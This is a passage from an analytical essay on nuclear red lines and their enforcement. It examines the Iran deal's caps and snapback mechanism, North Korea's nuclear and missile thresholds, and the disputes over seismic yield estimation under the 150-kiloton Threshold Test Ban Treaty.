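Between Netanyahu's cartoon bomb and the airstrikes of 2025, governments made one serious attempt to limit Iranian enrichment without tying a threat of war to a single threshold. In July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran accepted a long list of caps on its nuclear programme, and the others agreed to lift sanctions. Obama's military threat still stood, but the penalty for breaking a cap was now the return of sanctions.

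The text of the deal, annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), contains these limits among others:

| What the deal limited | Cap | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of hexafluoride gas | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type (IR-1), all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Uranium at the underground Fordow plant | None | 15 years |
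| Stock of heavy water, used in some reactors | About 130 tonnes | 15 years |

### Working back from a year

Negotiators derived the main numbers from breakout time. Before the deal, it was two to three months. The American energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, wrote in *A nuclear deal that offers a safer world*, published in Gulf News, that the caps would meet "our requirement of at least a year". American officials wanted that long to detect a violation and organise a response.

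Breakout time depends on how much enriched uranium a state has, how enriched it is, and the number and efficiency of its centrifuges (JINSA, 2022). The deal restricted all four, and negotiators could loosen one limit if they tightened another. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), the Obama administration first proposed 1,500 centrifuges and later reportedly accepted between 4,000 and 6,500. With that many running, Iran would have to keep a much smaller stockpile of enriched uranium to stay a year from a bomb.

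Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, and Simon Henderson explain the one-year breakout calculation in the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*. American officials credited each IR-1 centrifuge with 0.9 to 1 separative work unit a year, so 5,060 of them would need about a year to produce the roughly 5,000 units that one bomb requires.

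The permitted stock, 300 kilograms of gas at 3.67 percent, would give Iran a head start. By the formula in the previous section, producing it takes about a fifth of the work needed for 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Using it would cut the time to nine or ten months, plus the time needed to rearrange Iran's centrifuges. With a tonne of the same gas, the time would fall to between four and five months, so the cap on centrifuges would have achieved little without the cap on the stock.

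The caps also made a fast breakout harder to hide. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculates that, with the stock held at 300 kilograms, a four-week breakout would take 13 times the permitted centrifuge capacity.

The one-year breakout estimate was uncertain because it depended on how much each centrifuge could enrich. Iran rated its IR-1 centrifuges at 0.66 separative work units a year, but Heinonen and Henderson thought a remark by its nuclear chief implied about 1.3, which would cut breakout time to seven or eight months. They wanted a cap on total enrichment capacity, not only on the number of machines. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated that breakout time would fall from a year to four months by year 13 of the deal as Iran brought in better centrifuges.

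A year isn't a natural limit either. Lebovic points out that the United States needs less than a year to position forces for an attack, while new sanctions take considerably longer than a year to work. Deriving the caps from a target explained each number, but didn't make a small excess dangerous. On the figures above, another 10 kilograms of 3.67 percent uranium would have shortened breakout time by three or four days, and one more centrifuge by less than two hours.

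### How snapback worked

The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and added a rule for restoring its sanctions, known as snapback. A complaint against Iran would go through these steps:

1. A party complains to the Joint Commission, on which all the parties sit. The commission has 15 days to settle the matter.
2. The complaint can then go to foreign ministers, to a three-member advisory board, or to both at once. Each has 15 days, and the board's opinion isn't binding.
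3. If that fails, the Joint Commission has up to five days to consider the board's opinion.
4. A complainant that is still dissatisfied, and considers the breach "significant non-performance", can suspend its own commitments "in whole or in part", notify the Security Council, or do both.
5. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
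6. Unless the Council adopts that resolution or decides otherwise, the sanctions return at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day. The complainant can stop this by reporting that the parties have resolved the issue.

If nobody agreed to extra time, the whole process would take at most 65 days, which fits comfortably within a one-year breakout time.

New UN sanctions normally need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members, so Russia or China could have blocked any on Iran. Under snapback, keeping the sanctions off required nine votes and no veto, so the United States, Britain or France could each end the relief with a single veto.

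Snapback made the threat more believable because a complainant no longer had to win over Moscow and Beijing. Once a complaint reached the Council, the sanctions would return if it did nothing. But somebody still had to complain, and letting a small breach pass was as tempting as ever.

The size of the penalty strengthened this temptation. According to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), snapback restored "all of the provisions" of six earlier resolutions, with no option to restore only some. Iran had also said it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying. A government that used snapback to punish the breach of one cap therefore risked losing Iran's compliance with all the others.

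In June 2019 an American ambassador complained that Iran had installed 33 advanced centrifuges when the deal let it test 30, according to the United States Institute of Peace. It is hard to imagine anyone ending the deal over three centrifuges. New Zealand's foreign minister, who chaired the Council meeting in 2015, had urged members not to let "small missteps" derail it. Lebovic predicted in 2016 that foreign leaders would hesitate to act on a violation for fear that Iran would renounce every limit, and that experts would argue over whether the violation mattered.

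At the fourth step, a complainant could impose a smaller penalty by suspending only part of its own commitments. European governments did something like this in October 2023, when they kept some sanctions that the deal had scheduled for removal. By then Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 percent for more than two years.

### Iran's own ladder

President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and had reimposed American sanctions by November. A year after the withdrawal, Iran demanded that Europe help it sell oil despite those sanctions, according to The Jordan Times. It threatened to abandon further provisions every 60 days until the other parties met its demands, according to Naharnet's *What is Left of the 2015 Iran Nuclear Deal?*

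The dates below come mainly from USIP's *Timeline*. The record of formal complaints is in a letter from France, Germany and Britain (the E3), *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général* (2025).

| Date | Iran's step | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | Stock passes 300 kg | No formal complaint under the deal |
| 8 July 2019 | Enriches to 4.5% | No formal complaint |
| September 2019 | Drops research limits and installs advanced centrifuges | No formal complaint; new American sanctions follow an attack on Saudi oil sites blamed on Iran |
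| November 2019 | Enriches at Fordow; heavy water passes 130 tonnes | No formal complaint until January |
| 5 January 2020 | Drops the limit on centrifuge numbers | E3 start the dispute procedure on 14 January; the parties then extend it |
| November 2020 | Stock reaches 2,443 kg, about 12 times the limit | Joint Commission meets in December |
| 4 January 2021 | Enriches to 20% at Fordow | EU warns of a "considerable departure" from the deal |
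| February 2021 | Makes uranium metal; ends snap inspections | No snapback |
| 16 April 2021 | Enriches to 60% | No snapback; talks on restoring the deal run into 2022 |
| August 2021 | Has made 200 g of uranium metal enriched to 20% | Talks continue |

The January 2020 complaint was the first any party had made under the dispute procedure. Because the parties could extend each stage by consensus, the E3 were still relying on that complaint more than five years later.

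JINSA judged in *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019) that the first breach alone could shrink breakout time "steadily and significantly, but not precipitously." With the later breaches, breakout time fell from about 12 months under the deal to three or four by December 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021). In eighteen months Iran had removed most of the margin that negotiators designed the caps to protect, and no single breach had been alarming enough to trigger snapback. Iran even broke the ban on uranium at Fordow, a limit of zero, without an immediate penalty.

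The design of the penalty was only partly to blame for this. Snapback threatened Iran with the loss of sanctions relief, but the American withdrawal had already taken away much of that relief while Iran was keeping to the caps. Iran, like Syria in Bowen, Knopf and Moran's account, lacked assurance that complying would protect it. The E3 also opposed the American withdrawal and wanted to save the deal, so they had reasons to be patient even with larger breaches.

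Iran made a graduated threat of its own by taking small steps, most of which it could reverse if Europe met its demands. The steps failed to get sanctions lifted, but they worked very well as a way to advance the programme without provoking snapback. Iran didn't always keep to its timetable. USIP describes the early steps as "incremental and calibrated" and says the pace picked up after the assassination of nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020.

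Iran also answered mild penalties with further steps. Resolutions by the IAEA's board were easy to pass, but Iran responded to them by reducing inspectors' access and expanding its enrichment capacity. In June 2022 the board voted 30 to 2 to criticise Iran over unexplained traces of uranium, and Iran removed 27 monitoring cameras. After another resolution that November, it began enriching to 60 percent at Fordow. In response to a third, in November 2024, it ordered the start-up of many more advanced centrifuges, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*.

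### The attempts of 2020 and 2025

The United States was the first to try to use snapback. In August 2020 the Trump administration notified the Security Council of Iran's non-performance. It had left the deal two years earlier but argued that it could still complain because Resolution 2231 lists the United States among the participants. Nearly all the other Council members disagreed, including Britain and France, and the Council's president took no action. Washington announced in September that the sanctions had returned, but other governments acted as though they hadn't, and the Biden administration dropped the claim the following February. Snapback could get around a veto, but it still depended on governments agreeing that a participant had validly triggered it.

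The E3 had that standing but waited until 2025 to use it. By their figures, Iran's stock of enriched uranium had grown from 372 kilograms in November 2019 to 8,413 in May 2025. In a letter of 8 August, the E3 (2025) said they would trigger snapback unless Iran accepted a diplomatic solution or an extension by the end of the month. They notified the Council on 28 August.

The timing had more to do with the expiry of Resolution 2231 than with enrichment, which the June bombing had already stopped at the known plants. The resolution was due to expire on 18 October, and the right to snapback would expire with it. On any day in 2021 the E3 could tell themselves that waiting another month would make little difference, but if they had waited another month in September 2025, they would have lost the ability to threaten snapback. The expiry date gave them a clear cutoff, which the enrichment scale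 did not.

China and Russia proposed extending the deal's term by six months, to 18 April 2026 (Security Council Report, 2025). On 19 September, only four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, so no veto was needed to block it. A week later the Council rejected the proposed extension (Jewish Virtual Library, *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231*, 2025), and the sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

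Snapback worked as its drafters intended, in that Russia and China couldn't stop it, but it achieved much less in Iran. The restored resolutions prohibited all enrichment, lowering the legal limit from 3.67 percent to zero. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) called the notification unlawful and said the E3 had bypassed the dispute procedure. By November 2026, after a second war, Iran still had not let inspectors back into the bombed sites.

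### When a ladder beats a single line

Small penalties are more credible than large ones. In the earlier arithmetic, a defender that weighs only the next step needs a *V* above 25 to enforce a line against a step worth 5. Suppose it can also impose a sanction that harms the defender by 2 units and the rival by 4. The sanction doesn't undo the step, but the defender will impose it if *V* is above 2.

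The rival may still accept the sanction and keep going. If each step is worth 7 to the rival and the sanction takes away 4, the rival gains 3 per step and continues to the end of the scale.

A penalty that rises with each step can fix this. If the penalty is 4 for the first step, 6 for the second and 8 for the third, the rival will take two steps and stop. Those two steps will have done the defender 10 units of harm. If each sanction still hurts the defender half as much as it hurts the rival, the threat against the third step is credible only if *V* is above 4. The penalty should depend on the total distance the rival has moved, because otherwise the rival can reduce its penalty by taking one large step instead of two small ones.

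Gradually rising penalties suit a limit like the 300-kilogram cap, where a small excess does little harm and Iran can reverse it by shipping uranium abroad. One severe threat makes more sense for the last stretch before a bomb, where a single further step could do most of the remaining harm. JINSA thought a breakout time below two months could be too short to detect a dash for a bomb and respond effectively, which would leave no time to raise penalties gradually.

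The Iran deal had one severe penalty and very few milder ones. Its drafters could have tied a share of Iran's oil revenue to each cap, to be withheld when Iran exceeded the cap and released when it came back under. That would have given the E3 a proportionate response in July 2019, if the United States had still been in the deal and Iran had still been earning the revenue. But Iran might not have accepted this, since it had said it would treat even a partial return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying.

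## North Korean missile and nuclear thresholds

Israel and the United States eventually bombed Iran, which had no nuclear weapon. North Korea built nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, crossing most of the limits that American and South Korean leaders announced, but neither the United States nor South Korea attacked it. Some of those limits applied to continuous quantities, such as missile range, and others to discrete events, such as a nuclear test. Comparing the two kinds helps show whether leaders fail to enforce red lines because the quantity is continuous or because enforcement is too dangerous.

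| Date | Limit | What North Korea did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1994 | No unloading of reactor fuel without inspectors | Began unloading it in May | Washington prepared sanctions |
| Spring 1994 | No extracting plutonium from that fuel | Held off until 2003 | A strike plan, then a deal |
| May 2003 | No nuclear weapons in North Korea | Tested one in October 2006 | UN sanctions |
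| October 2006 | No transfer of nuclear weapons or material | Had been helping Syria build a reactor | No military response against North Korea |
| January 2017 | No nuclear weapon able to reach "parts of the U.S." | Flew three intercontinental missiles that year | Sanctions, exercises and threats |
| August 2017 | No finished intercontinental missile with a nuclear warhead | Flew a larger missile in November | More sanctions, then summits |

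### The plutonium at Yongbyon

In 1994 the spent fuel from North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs. Extracting the plutonium would require separating it chemically from the rest of the fuel, a step called reprocessing. Defense Secretary William Perry warned that the United States would seek UN sanctions if North Korea unloaded the fuel without inspectors present. North Korea began unloading it on 14 May anyway, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Defusing North Korea's Nuclear Threat*. The Clinton administration took reprocessing more seriously than unloading. Ashton Carter, then an assistant secretary of defense, told PBS that reprocessing would carry North Korea "across the nuclear finish line".

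Perry ordered a plan to destroy Yongbyon with conventional precision weapons. Ashton Carter (2003) told the Senate in *Three Crises with North Korea* that the Pentagon had been very confident the strike would bury the plutonium and set the programme back many years. But North Korea might have responded by shelling Seoul and invading the South. According to PBS, General Gary Luck, the top American commander in Korea, told President Clinton to expect "one million killed and one trillion spent".

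Perry said in Frontline's *william perry* (2003) that the administration was willing to risk a war but not to start one. It set aside the strike and prepared sanctions, although North Korea had said it would treat them as an act of war. Perry was briefing Clinton on plans to reinforce American troops when former President Jimmy Carter telephoned from North Korea. The North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, had offered to stop the programme at Yongbyon in return for a different type of reactor.

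The resulting deal, the Agreed Framework, froze Yongbyon for eight years. Ashton Carter estimated that without it, North Korea could have had about fifty bombs' worth of plutonium by 2003. The line against reprocessing held for a time, backed by an attractive offer and a real risk of war. But the deal didn't cover missiles, and nobody outside North Korea knew what had happened to a smaller amount of plutonium it had extracted in 1989.

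The 1994 Agreed Framework collapsed in late 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme. Within months North Korea was reportedly trucking the fuel rods out of Yongbyon, so an airstrike there could no longer bury them. Ashton Carter called this "the disaster we faced in 1994".

Perry still saw a threshold ahead, at six or seven bombs. He considered that a different kind of threat from one or two, because North Korea could then test one, sell another and still have some left to threaten its neighbours. This is a better justification than most numerical limits have, but it doesn't make the fifth bomb much worse than the fourth.

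### From "will not tolerate" to a nuclear test

On 14 May 2003 President George W. Bush and South Korea's president, Roh Moo-hyun, declared that they "will not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea". Their *Joint Statement* (The American Presidency Project, 2003) also committed them to eliminating the programme through "peaceful means". Bush repeated the line nine days later and threatened unspecified "tougher measures". The CIA already believed that North Korea had one or two bombs, so by its estimate North Korea had crossed the line before Bush stated it.

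A senior official told The Washington Times (2003) that the US government had decided "not to draw red lines", because the North Koreans would push up to any line to see whether they could provoke a response. The government was already turning its attention to nuclear exports. Cornwell (2003), in *US admits it cannot stop North Korea's nuclear programme*, saw this shift as a tacit admission that the government could do little about production.

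In June 2006 North Korea prepared to launch a Taepodong-2 missile. Carter and Perry (2006), in *If Necessary, Strike and Destroy*, urged Bush to threaten to destroy the missile on its launch pad, perhaps with a cruise missile fired from a submarine. The Taepodong was thin-skinned and full of fuel, so the strike would probably make it explode. An interception in flight would come too late to deny North Korea's engineers much of their test data. Carter and Perry expected South Korea to oppose the strike, but they thought the North was unlikely to start a war that would destroy its own regime.

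Vice President Dick Cheney rejected a preemptive strike that day, saying that anyone planning to strike another nation had "better be prepared to not just fire one shot" (Mannion, 2006, *Cheney Rebuffs Call For Pre-Emptive Strike On North Korean Missile Site*). North Korea launched the missile on 4 July, and it failed. Carter and Perry then renewed their proposal in *The Case for a Preemptive Strike on North Korea's Missiles*.

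North Korea announced its first nuclear test on 9 October. Two days later, Bush said he had no intention of attacking, according to RFE/RL's *Bush Warns Of 'Serious Repercussions' For Pyongyang* (2006). The Security Council banned trade with North Korea in major weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries.

Bush (2006) drew a new line in *Remarks on the Situation in North Korea*. He said that a transfer of "nuclear weapons or material" would be a grave threat, and that he would hold North Korea "fully accountable" for it. He later refused to say how he would do so, according to AP's *Bush warns N. Korea*.

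Bush's warning about "nuclear weapons or material" didn't clearly cover reactor designs and technical advice, which North Korea could also sell. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor in Syria that, according to American intelligence, North Korea had helped to build. Much of this help came before the warning. In 2008 Bush's administration removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism to keep disarmament talks going.

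### How far the missiles could fly

In its 2017 tests, North Korea fired its long-range missiles almost straight up, so they landed in the sea west of Japan. Analysts calculated how far each would have flown on a normal path. The range estimates for the intercontinental missiles are David Wright's, as given in the Carnegie Endowment's *Assessing North Korea's Progress in Developing a Nuclear-armed ICBM* (2018). The other estimates come from Wright's *North Korea's Missile in New Test Would Have 4,500 km Range* (2017), CSIS's *Hwasong-12 (KN-17)*, SIPRI and Mannion.

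| Launch | Missile | Estimated range | American territory in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2017 | Extended-range Scud | 1,000 km | None |
| July 2006 | Taepodong-2 | Up to 6,700 km | Launch failed |
| December 2012 and February 2016 | Satellite launcher based on the Taepodong-2 | 12,000 km if used as a missile | Flown only as a space rocket |
| 14 May 2017 | Hwasong-12 | 4,500 km | Guam and the western tip of the Aleutians |
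| 4 July 2017 | Hwasong-14 | 6,700 km | Alaska and western Hawaii |
| 28 July 2017 | Hwasong-14 | 10,400 km | All but the south-east of the mainland |
| 28 November 2017 | Hwasong-15 | 13,000 km | All of the mainland |

The missile's range also depends on the weight of its payload. Raising the Hwasong-14's payload from 250 to 300 kilograms shortens its range by roughly 1,600 kilometres, or about 32 kilometres per kilogram, according to 38 North's *North Korea's Hwasong-14 ICBM* (2018). With a payload of about 500 kilograms, estimates of its range run from just under 6,000 kilometres to 8,000 kilometres, which is about the distance from North Korea to Seattle.

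The missile tested on 28 July was probably carrying much less weight. Two cameras in Japan filmed an object falling from it. The object slowed so sharply that Wright and two colleagues tentatively concluded that it contained no mock warhead. North Korea may have left out the weight to make the missile look more capable.

### Which flight crossed the line?

In his New Year's address for 2017, Kim Jong Un said that North Korea was in the final stage of preparing to test an intercontinental missile. Trump (2017), in *Tweets of January 2, 2017*, described the missile as "a nuclear weapon capable of reaching parts of the U.S." and added, "It won't happen!" Acton (2017), in *Can Trump Enforce His Red Line on North Korea?*, treated the tweet as a red line.

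The missile North Korea tested in May could probably reach the United States, if Guam counts as part of it. The missile tested on 4 July could reach Alaska, and the one tested on 28 July could perhaps reach Seattle, depending on the weight of the warhead. The November missile could almost certainly reach at least most of the mainland. Trump's line also specified a nuclear weapon, so until North Korea proved that its warhead worked, he could say that none of these flights had crossed it.

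President Moon Jae-in of South Korea drew a similar line on 17 August. He said that North Korea would cross it by completing an intercontinental missile and fitting a nuclear warhead to it, and he thought North Korea was getting close (Kim, 2017, *Moon's N. Korean red line remark causes stir*). *North Korea Has Already Crossed Moon Jae-in's Red Line* (The Diplomat, 2017) argued that North Korea had already crossed the line, because American intelligence agencies believed it could put compact warheads on its missiles.

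At the same press conference, Moon promised there would be no war and said Seoul effectively had a veto over American military action (The Jakarta Post, 2017). He warned only that further provocations would bring new sanctions (NK News, *Moon says North Korea developing nuclear-armed missile would be "red line"*).

After the November flight, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis said that the new missile could hit "everywhere in the world", according to the Arms Control Association. But a nuclear missile needs more than range, and the Carnegie paper describes three remaining doubts:

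- **Re-entry.** The warhead has to survive the heat of falling back through the atmosphere. A steep test flight produces a higher peak rate of heating, while a normal flight produces more heat in total, so surviving one doesn't prove that a warhead would survive the other.
- **Warhead size.** North Korea's sixth nuclear test, in September 2017, probably had a yield above 100 kilotons and probably used a thermonuclear device. Outsiders didn't know whether such a device would fit on the missile.
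- **Accuracy.** Some American and South Korean officials said that North Korea hadn't finished a system for steering the warhead as it fell. American intercontinental missiles don't have one either, and missing by a few miles matters little when the target is a city.

In January 2018 CIA director Mike Pompeo said that North Korea was "a handful of months" from being able to deliver a nuclear weapon to the United States. That same month General Paul Selva, the second-ranking American military officer, said the United States had to "place the bet" that Kim Jong Un might already have the necessary parts. A leader who wanted to avoid war could cite Pompeo's estimate. North Korea could still claim success, and in April it announced a halt to testing on the grounds that it had mastered mounting warheads on missiles.

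The responses in 2017 stopped short of force. American and South Korean troops held a live missile drill the day after the first Hwasong-14 flight. In September the Security Council capped North Korea's imports of refined petroleum at 2 million barrels a year, and after the November flight it cut the cap to 500,000. Trump then met Kim three times in 2018 and 2019.

### Tests and official positions up to 2026

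The talks collapsed in 2019 because Trump expected complete denuclearization, and North Korea resumed intercontinental tests in 2022. It has since made 18 November a holiday to commemorate a Hwasong-17 flight that year, according to *Pionyang conmemora su 'Día del Misil' en un año de más ensayos* (Valdés, 2026).

North Korea revealed another intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-20, in 2025. In early October 2026 it launched a "hypersonic" ballistic missile that may be able to manoeuvre around defences (Panda, 2026, *How North Korea's newest 'hypersonic' missile could foil adversary defenses*). It tested another missile on 12 October, and Kim promised to keep developing such weapons (Zwirko, 2026, *Kim Jong Un opens new weapons museum*). Satellite images suggest that North Korea tested a long-range missile engine in November, around the time Trump visited China and proposed meeting Kim (Zwirko,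 2026, *North Korea appears to have tested ICBM engine*).

The American position remains "complete" denuclearization, according to The Korea Times' *State Dept. reaffirms US commitment to 'complete' denuclearization of N. Korea* (2026). The State Department repeated it in August, a week after Trump declined to say whether that was his goal in talking to Kim. North Korea calls its nuclear status irreversible. In *On North Korea's nukes, Donald Trump has set himself up for failure* (4 December 2026), Feng expects that Trump will have to accept Kim's bombs to get a meeting. China has also stopped pressing for denuclearization in public, and its official summaries of Kim's last three meetings with Xi Jinping did not mention it.

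### A smooth scale or a terrible war?

Missile range increases continuously, which helps explain why no state went to war over another thousand kilometres of it. This doesn't easily explain why no state used force after North Korea's nuclear tests, which were discrete events. North Korea announced all six between 2006 and 2017, and foreign seismometers detected them. If continuity were the main obstacle to enforcement, a nuclear test should have been a good moment to use force.

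In the arithmetic of small steps, a jump of 40 units of harm was enough to justify enforcement at a loss of 30. Suppose that a strike on North Korea would itself do the defender little harm but might start a war that did 200. Leaving aside *V*, the strike is worthwhile only if

probability of war × 200 < harm averted.

If a war would do 200 units of harm, a strike that averts 40 is worthwhile only if the chance of war is below 20 percent, and one that averts 5 only if the chance is below 2.5 percent. Destroying Yongbyon in 1994 might have averted 80, which would justify a risk of up to 40 percent, but Perry thought war was "quite likely". Sanctions carried a smaller risk, so the administration could sensibly prepare them and still refuse to bomb. The argument in 2006 was also largely about the probability of war. Carter and Perry thought war unlikely, while Cheney was evidently less willing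 to assume that a single strike would end the conflict.

Smaller steps justify less risk of war, so it still matters that the scale is continuous. But a war would be so destructive that even a large step justifies only a modest risk.

Trump bombed Syria in 2017 after a sarin attack, a discrete event, and bombed Iran's enrichment plants in 2025 after years of movement along a continuous scale. He did not bomb North Korea after its missile flights or its nuclear test in 2017. Syria could do little to retaliate, and Iran and its allies were much weaker by 2025, but North Korea could shell Seoul and probably had nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because South Korea also opposed a strike and China is North Korea's ally. Ghouta complicates it further, because Obama didn't strike there even though the crossing was obvious and Syria was weak.

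A nuclear test is a less decisive case than it looks, because it adds little danger if other governments already believe the country has a bomb. By 2006 North Korea had moved its plutonium, so bombing Yongbyon would have achieved much less than in 1994. The danger of war therefore wasn't the only reason for restraint after the test. In 1994, however, the plutonium was in one place and the Pentagon was confident that a strike would bury it, yet the prospect of war was enough to make Perry set the strike aside.

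Discrete events mattered more when the punishment was easier to impose, as with sanctions. The Security Council adopted new sanctions after each of the six nuclear tests, while many shorter-range missile launches drew only a statement or no response. In May 2022, Russia and China vetoed new sanctions over North Korea's intercontinental missile flights.

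## The 150-kiloton and zero-yield limits on nuclear tests

Foreign governments could easily tell that North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon, but it is harder to tell whether a test exceeded a size limit. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep testing but cap the yield, the energy an explosion releases. They then spent more than a decade arguing over readings close to the cap.

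President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It prohibits underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons. A kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 13 kilotons.

The 150-kiloton limit had no special physical significance. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, as van der Vink and Paine recount in *The Politics of Verification* (1993). Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the American offer because the secretary of defense insisted on at least 150. The United States and the Soviet Union both said in 1976 that they would observe the limit, but neither ratified the treaty until 1990. A violator mainly risked humiliation and the loss of this and other agreements.

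### From a tremor to a yield

An underground explosion sends out waves like those of an earthquake. Seismologists measure the first waves to reach distant stations and calculate a magnitude:

*m* = log(*A*/*T*) + *C*

Here *A* is the height of the largest early wave in nanometres, *T* is the length of one wave cycle in seconds, and *C* corrects for distance. A second formula relates the magnitude to the yield *Y* in kilotons:

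*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y* + *d*

Explosions of known yield supply *a* and *b*, and *d* corrects for the geology of the test site.

American scientists derived their values from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for Congress, explains why these values overstated the size of Soviet tests. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and solid, so the same bomb produces stronger waves there, by about 0.3 to 0.4 units of magnitude. The same effect had appeared in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

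Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in *d* produces a large error in *Y*. The United States kept its own values of *a* and *b* secret, but if *b* were 0.8 and the right value of *d* were 0.35, a 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would appear to be about 410 kilotons with no correction and about 250 with half the correction. In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific reviewers adopted roughly half the correction the data suggested, to be sure they didn't underestimate Soviet tests.

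### False alarms and misses

Yield estimates scatter even when the correction is right. In 1974 American officials thought their estimates were good to a factor of two, which in seismology means that 95 percent of estimates fall between half and double the true yield. Estimates for a 150-kiloton test would usually fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and half of them would fall between 118 and 190.

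An accuser has to choose a reading at which to allege a violation. A low cutoff produces false alarms, in which a state that kept to the limit stands accused. A high cutoff produces misses. If the errors are random and follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the choice looks like this:

| Accuse when the reading exceeds | False alarm, true yield 150 kt | Miss, true yield 200 kt | Miss, true yield 300 kt |
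|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kt | 50% | 21% | 2.5% |
| 200 kt | 21% | 50% | 13% |
| 300 kt | 2.5% | 87% | 50% |

Over a long series of tests, even the most lenient cutoff can make a state that obeys the limit appear to have broken it. If a state tests twenty times at exactly 150 kilotons, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one test will be measured at more than 300 kilotons.

A state that wants no more than a 2.5 percent chance that a test will be measured above the treaty's 150-kiloton limit has to keep the test to 75 kilotons. To keep the total risk that low across twenty tests, it would have to hold each one to about 52 kilotons, though that figure relies on the bell curve far from its middle, where the curve is least reliable. With a measurement method good to a factor of 1.3, the state could run a single test at 115 kilotons with the same 2.5 percent risk.

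Random error helps a cheater much less than these ranges suggest. A 300-kiloton test has only a 1 in 40 chance of reading 150 or less, and three such tests have a 1 in 64,000 chance of all doing so. The cheater also can't control the direction of the error, so a 300-kiloton test might read as 450. A systematic error shifts every reading the same way, so if the Soviet Union had known that Americans were underestimating its tests, it could have exceeded the limit repeatedly. The Americans were actually overestimating them, which made legal tests look illegal.

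Designers can't predict a bomb's yield exactly, so the negotiators expected some tests to exceed the limit by accident. The two governments agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, but they did not specify how large a "slight" breach could be. The Office of Technology Assessment compared a reading of 160 kilotons to driving at 58.7 miles an hour in a 55 zone, where the police would let the driver go. The office thought that, by the same standard, an accusation would need a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons.

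### The charge of "likely" violations

The US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons as soon as the limit took effect in 1976. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. The Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of a "likely violation".

Some of the accusers thought the geological correction was a political trick. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, the Carter administration used the correction to bring tests of around 300 kilotons under the limit on paper, and within a year the Soviets were again testing at what looked like double the limit. Others pointed out that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan had grown markedly about two years after the treaty. But a similar increase had occurred there before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may have moved its bigger tests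 from the Arctic.

The suspicion was understandable, because Washington had changed its formula after getting readings it didn't like. But the geological difference between the Nevada and Soviet test sites was real. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on the failure to account for it properly. Waves that travel along the Earth's surface mostly bypass the hot rock under Nevada, and comparing them with the deeper waves revealed the same difference.

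Some methods gave best estimates above 150 kilotons for about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests. The same methods put about as many American tests above the limit, as one would expect if both countries were testing right up to it. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past explosions. Four of these could be checked against a Norwegian station's recordings of another type of seismic wave, and the yields estimated from those recordings agreed with the published ones to within a factor of 1.3.

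The administration wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Technicians bury an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the speed at which the shock wave crushes the cable indicates the yield. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a test at its own site. CORRTEX measured the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported an estimate of 140 kilotons from distant Soviet seismic stations. The State Department declared the test "in conformity" with the treaty.

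For the Soviet test that September, Sykes and Ekstrom used two kinds of seismic wave to estimate its yield at 113 kilotons in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, very close to the on-site measurements. Only two tests were compared, but they gave little reason to think that seismic methods were much less accurate than the cable.

The joint experiment led to new verification rules in June 1990. They provided for both kinds of measurement, with seismic monitoring of every test planned above 50 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The treaty entered into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier, so the new rules never applied to a Soviet test.

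This understandably looked arbitrary from Moscow, because American officials chose both the geological correction and how much doubt to tolerate. In 1974 they considered yield estimates accurate to within a factor of two good enough, but by 1987 they were asking for a factor of 1.3, although the limit was still 150 kilotons. In 1988 the head of the US arms control agency told Congress that violations were likely because the United States could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt, treating the weakness of American instruments as evidence of Soviet guilt. But when an American test appeared to exceed the limit, officials gave themselves the benefit of the doubt.

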